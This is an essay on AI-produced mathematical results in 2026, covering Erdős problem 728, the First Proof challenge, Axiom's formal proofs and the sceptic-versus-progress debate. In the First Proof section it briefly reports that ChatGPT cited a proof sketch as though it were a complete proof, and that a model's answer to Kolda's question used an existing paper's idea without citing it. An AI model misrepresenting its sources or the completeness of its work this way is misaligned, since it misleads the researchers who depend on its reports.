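The problem is about factorials, such as $5!=5\cdot4\cdot3\cdot2\cdot1$. Suppose $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,k!$, where $k=a+b-n$. How large can $k$ be? With $n=10$, $a=7$ and $b=5$, $k$ is 2 and the division works, since $10!\,2!$ is 12 times $7!\,5!$. Raising $a$ to 8 makes $k=3$, and the division fails because the quotient is 4.5.

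The theorem is that $k$ can be about as large as any chosen multiple of $\log n$. More exactly, for any constants $0<C_1<C_2$ and $0<\varepsilon<1/2$, there are infinitely many examples with

$$C_1\log n<k<C_2\log n,$$

where $a$ and $b$ both lie between $\varepsilon n$ and $(1-\varepsilon)n$.

The proof takes $n=2m$, $b=m$ and $a=m+k$, which turns the condition into

$$\binom{m+k}{k}\ \text{ divides }\ \binom{2m}{m}.$$

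It then uses Ernst Kummer's theorem that the number of times a prime $p$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ equals the number of carries when adding $m$ to itself in base $p$. In the example, $m=5$, which is 101 in binary. Adding 101 to itself produces two carries, so $\binom{10}{5}=252$ is divisible by 4 but not by 8. But $\binom83=56$ is divisible by 8, so $k=3$ fails.

So $m$ must produce many carries in base $p$ for every prime $p$ up to $2k$, and none of the numbers from $m+1$ to $m+k$ may be divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime, as 8 is in the example. The proof counts the values of $m$ between $M$ and $2M$ that break either rule and shows that, for large $M$, some values remain.

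Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, wrote up the argument in ordinary mathematics. He describes #728 as the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously" by an AI system, but notes that Erdős and Carl Pomerance had used similar strategies on related questions. Pomerance soon extended his earlier work to get comparable results.

People contributed more than the word "autonomously" suggests. The original question has easy answers if $a$ and $b$ can be very large, so users of Bloom's site had to work out what Erdős probably meant. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields medalist, wrote that the AI had also received some feedback on a first attempt.

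### First Proof

Anyone who tries AI on the Erdős problems can pick the ones that look promising and not report their failures. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) designed *First Proof* to avoid this. They took ten questions from their unpublished research, in fields from symplectic geometry to numerical linear algebra. They already had a proof of each, at most about five pages long. They posted the questions on 5 February and kept the answers encrypted until the end of 13 February.

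One question, from Tamara Kolda, concerns a table of data in several dimensions with most entries missing. Analysing it requires solving a large system of equations, and she asked for a fast method that avoids work proportional to the size of the full table. The best answer from a public AI model was more efficient than her own. She then searched for its main idea and found it in an existing paper, which the model had not cited.

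Most other answers from public models failed. Abouzaid and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro themselves and judged only two questions correctly answered, Kolda's and one that closely resembled a published theorem. OpenAI and Google did better with systems that the public could not use:

| System | Questions it appears to have solved | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Public models, tested by the organizers | 9, 10 | Entered a standard prompt |
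| OpenAI's internal model | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | Suggested strategies to retry, asked for clarifications, chose the best attempts |
| Google DeepMind's Aletheia | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 | Chose between the answers of two versions |

Together the two companies' systems solved eight questions. Amateurs and mathematicians who linked several public models solved only one question beyond the organizers' two, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

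Question 7 was probably the most impressive success because Shmuel Weinberger, who contributed it, had listed it as open in a 2023 book before he and two colleagues solved it. Nobody is known to have solved question 1 with AI, even though Martin Hairer, who set it, had posted a sketch of the proof on his website. ChatGPT found the sketch and cited it as if it were a full proof.

The organizers did not grade the answers, so these scores rest on informal judgments. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its initial claim to have solved question 2 after reading the organizers' comments. For *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026), Feng, Jung and colleagues asked at least two academic mathematicians, some partly affiliated with Google, about each question. On question 8, five of seven accepted the proof. The other two found no error but thought it left out too much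 detail.

Feng and colleagues also credited Aletheia for returning no answer to the other four questions. That makes a system much easier to use, although each of the two versions submitted at least one answer that the experts rejected.

There is no sign that Axiom took part in First Proof. Scientific American called start-ups working on AI for mathematics "conspicuously absent" from the first round, without naming any. Axiom was also absent from the second round in June, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). That round admitted only software that runs on publicly available models, which probably ruled out AxiomProver. The organizers also wanted proofs that a mathematician could read, whereas AxiomProver is built to produce Lean files.

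### Axiom's results next to the others

| Result | Who posed it, and who had tried it | Already published? | What people did | Formal proof? | Value to specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel's conjecture | Fel; hardly anyone else had tried | No | Wrote out the formula and definitions | Yes | Modest; a combinatorics journal accepted it |
| Chen–Gendron conjecture | Dawei Chen and Gendron; few others had tried | No, but it follows from two published results | Reduced the geometry to counting; set a second task | One identity | Completes published formulas in geometry |
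| Partial regularity theorem | The paper's authors; nobody else | Apparently not | Wrote the exact theorem | Yes | Small |
| Dead-end density result | Grew out of work by Miller's group | Yes, in 1947 | Asked for the density without giving it | Yes | Little, as it was known |
| Erdős problem 728 | Erdős and coauthors; little sign of other attempts | No, but similar results were | Clarified the question, gave some feedback | Yes | Small; variations solved two more problems |
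| First Proof, eight questions | The organizers, who had solved them | Not in full; some had close precedents | Almost nothing (Google) or some guidance (OpenAI) | No | Useful steps in larger papers |

Axiom's results are hard to distinguish from the others by difficulty. Few people had attempted any of these problems, apart from the First Proof questions, whose authors had each needed an original idea. The Chen–Gendron conjecture is the most likely to have resisted a serious attempt, since Chen and Gendron had tried to prove it and had also consulted a number theorist.

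First Proof is much better evidence of how often a system succeeds. The organizers chose the ten questions before anyone ran a model on them for the challenge, so six out of ten is a meaningful success rate, even if experts can argue about one of the six. Axiom's four successes don't give a success rate because they didn't come from a set of problems fixed in advance.

Axiom's strongest point is verification. Mathematicians spent days working out which First Proof answers were right, and OpenAI changed its mind about one. With a complete formal proof, they would only have had to check that the formal statement matched the question. But most of the First Proof questions would have been hard even to state in Lean, and Axiom had looked for problems that Mathlib could already support. Axiom was also not the first to combine a new AI solution with a formal proof, since Aristotle's proof for problem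 728 came a month before Axiom's papers.

The amount of human help varied even more elsewhere. In January, Ravi Vakil and two other mathematicians posted a paper on ways of placing a sphere inside certain geometric spaces. A Google system had proved a simple case so clearly that they saw how to handle the general one, and the system then filled in the details. Vakil told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*) that he was not sure whose idea it had been. By contrast, Aletheia produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). AxiomProver's runs fall in between, because people prepared the problems and wrote the papers but stayed out of the search for a proof.

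### Easy problems or rapid progress?

Many mathematicians thought these systems were solving minor problems with known methods. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that most Erdős problems are isolated questions whose solutions have no wider consequences. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that "every individual result has been vastly overhyped by certain corners of the Internet". Carlo Pagano, who had worked on DeepMind's Erdős study, wanted the systems tested on problems of broader interest.

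The failure rate is the best evidence for this view. DeepMind found new solutions to four of 700 problems, or fewer than 1%, which is what one would expect if a long list of neglected questions contains a few easy ones. Tao described AI's record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Some successes were less novel than they seemed. Liu notes that Problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro also solved in January, had been used in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

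Axiom's papers fit this description well. All four proofs rely on standard methods, and Mirsky had already published one of the results. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, an organizer of First Proof, as saying that its correct AI solutions had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". The Chen–Gendron proof also consists largely of nineteenth-century lemmas.

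Others paid more attention to how quickly the systems were improving. OpenAI's First Proof model was still in training during the challenge. It first solved questions 9 and 10, then at least three more over the following days. Some of that gain may have come from strategies people suggested, but the questions stayed the same. Tao, though cautious about unreported failures, saw the solution to problem 728 as a sign of a "genuine increase in capability" in recent months.

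In April, Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt and got a solution to Erdős problem 1196. It concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, such as $\{2,5,9,21\}$. Erdős scored each set by summing $1/(a\log a)$ over its members, and he conjectured that the highest possible score falls to 1 as the smallest number in the set grows. Jared Duker Lichtman, who had proved a related conjecture of Erdős's in his doctoral thesis, had tried this one and got stuck.

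According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, everyone who worked on the problem had started with the same standard steps. The model instead used a formula that was well known in neighbouring areas but that nobody had thought to apply here. Its proof was poorly written, so Tao and Lichtman had to extract the idea and shorten the proof. They already saw other uses for the idea. The Chen–Gendron proof is a smaller example of applying a known idea to a new problem.

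The second round of First Proof measured progress more carefully. In June, two or three expert referees read each answer without knowing which system had written it. Seven of ten new questions received at least one answer that was correct or needed only minor revisions. All four systems ran on public models. Public models had solved two questions in February, but the comparison is rough because the questions were different and three of the systems added elaborate software around the models. But the organizers had kept only questions that several strong public models failed in a preliminary test. The referees found that the systems often spelled out routine steps and hurried over the hardest ones.

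These two views are compatible, since one is about how good the systems were in February and the other about how fast they were improving, and Litt held both. In January he put AI at "about the level of a contest problem", as The Algorithmic Bridge recalls, and after the first round of First Proof he wrote that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer". Axiom published no earlier attempts at similar problems, so its papers give little evidence of how fast AI was improving, and the case for rapid progress rested mainly on other systems.

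### The rest of 2026

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Erdős conjectured that among $n$ points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than $n$. The model used algebraic number theory to construct arrangements with more such pairs. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" and that no earlier AI proof had come close. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, a polynomial map that can be reversed near every point but still sends two different points to the same place.

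Next to these results, February's four theorems look minor as mathematics, and the sceptics were right about that. But it would have been wrong to conclude that AI could solve only neglected problems. As late as April, Tao thought that AI systems were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math", and seven months later one of them had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The later breakthroughs came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so they don't show that AxiomProver was close to similar results in February, but they do make Axiom's emphasis on formal proof look well judged. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code with only a short explanatory note, so mathematicians had to rely on the proof checker from the start. Axiom's February papers gave them a written proof they could follow as well as a formal one.
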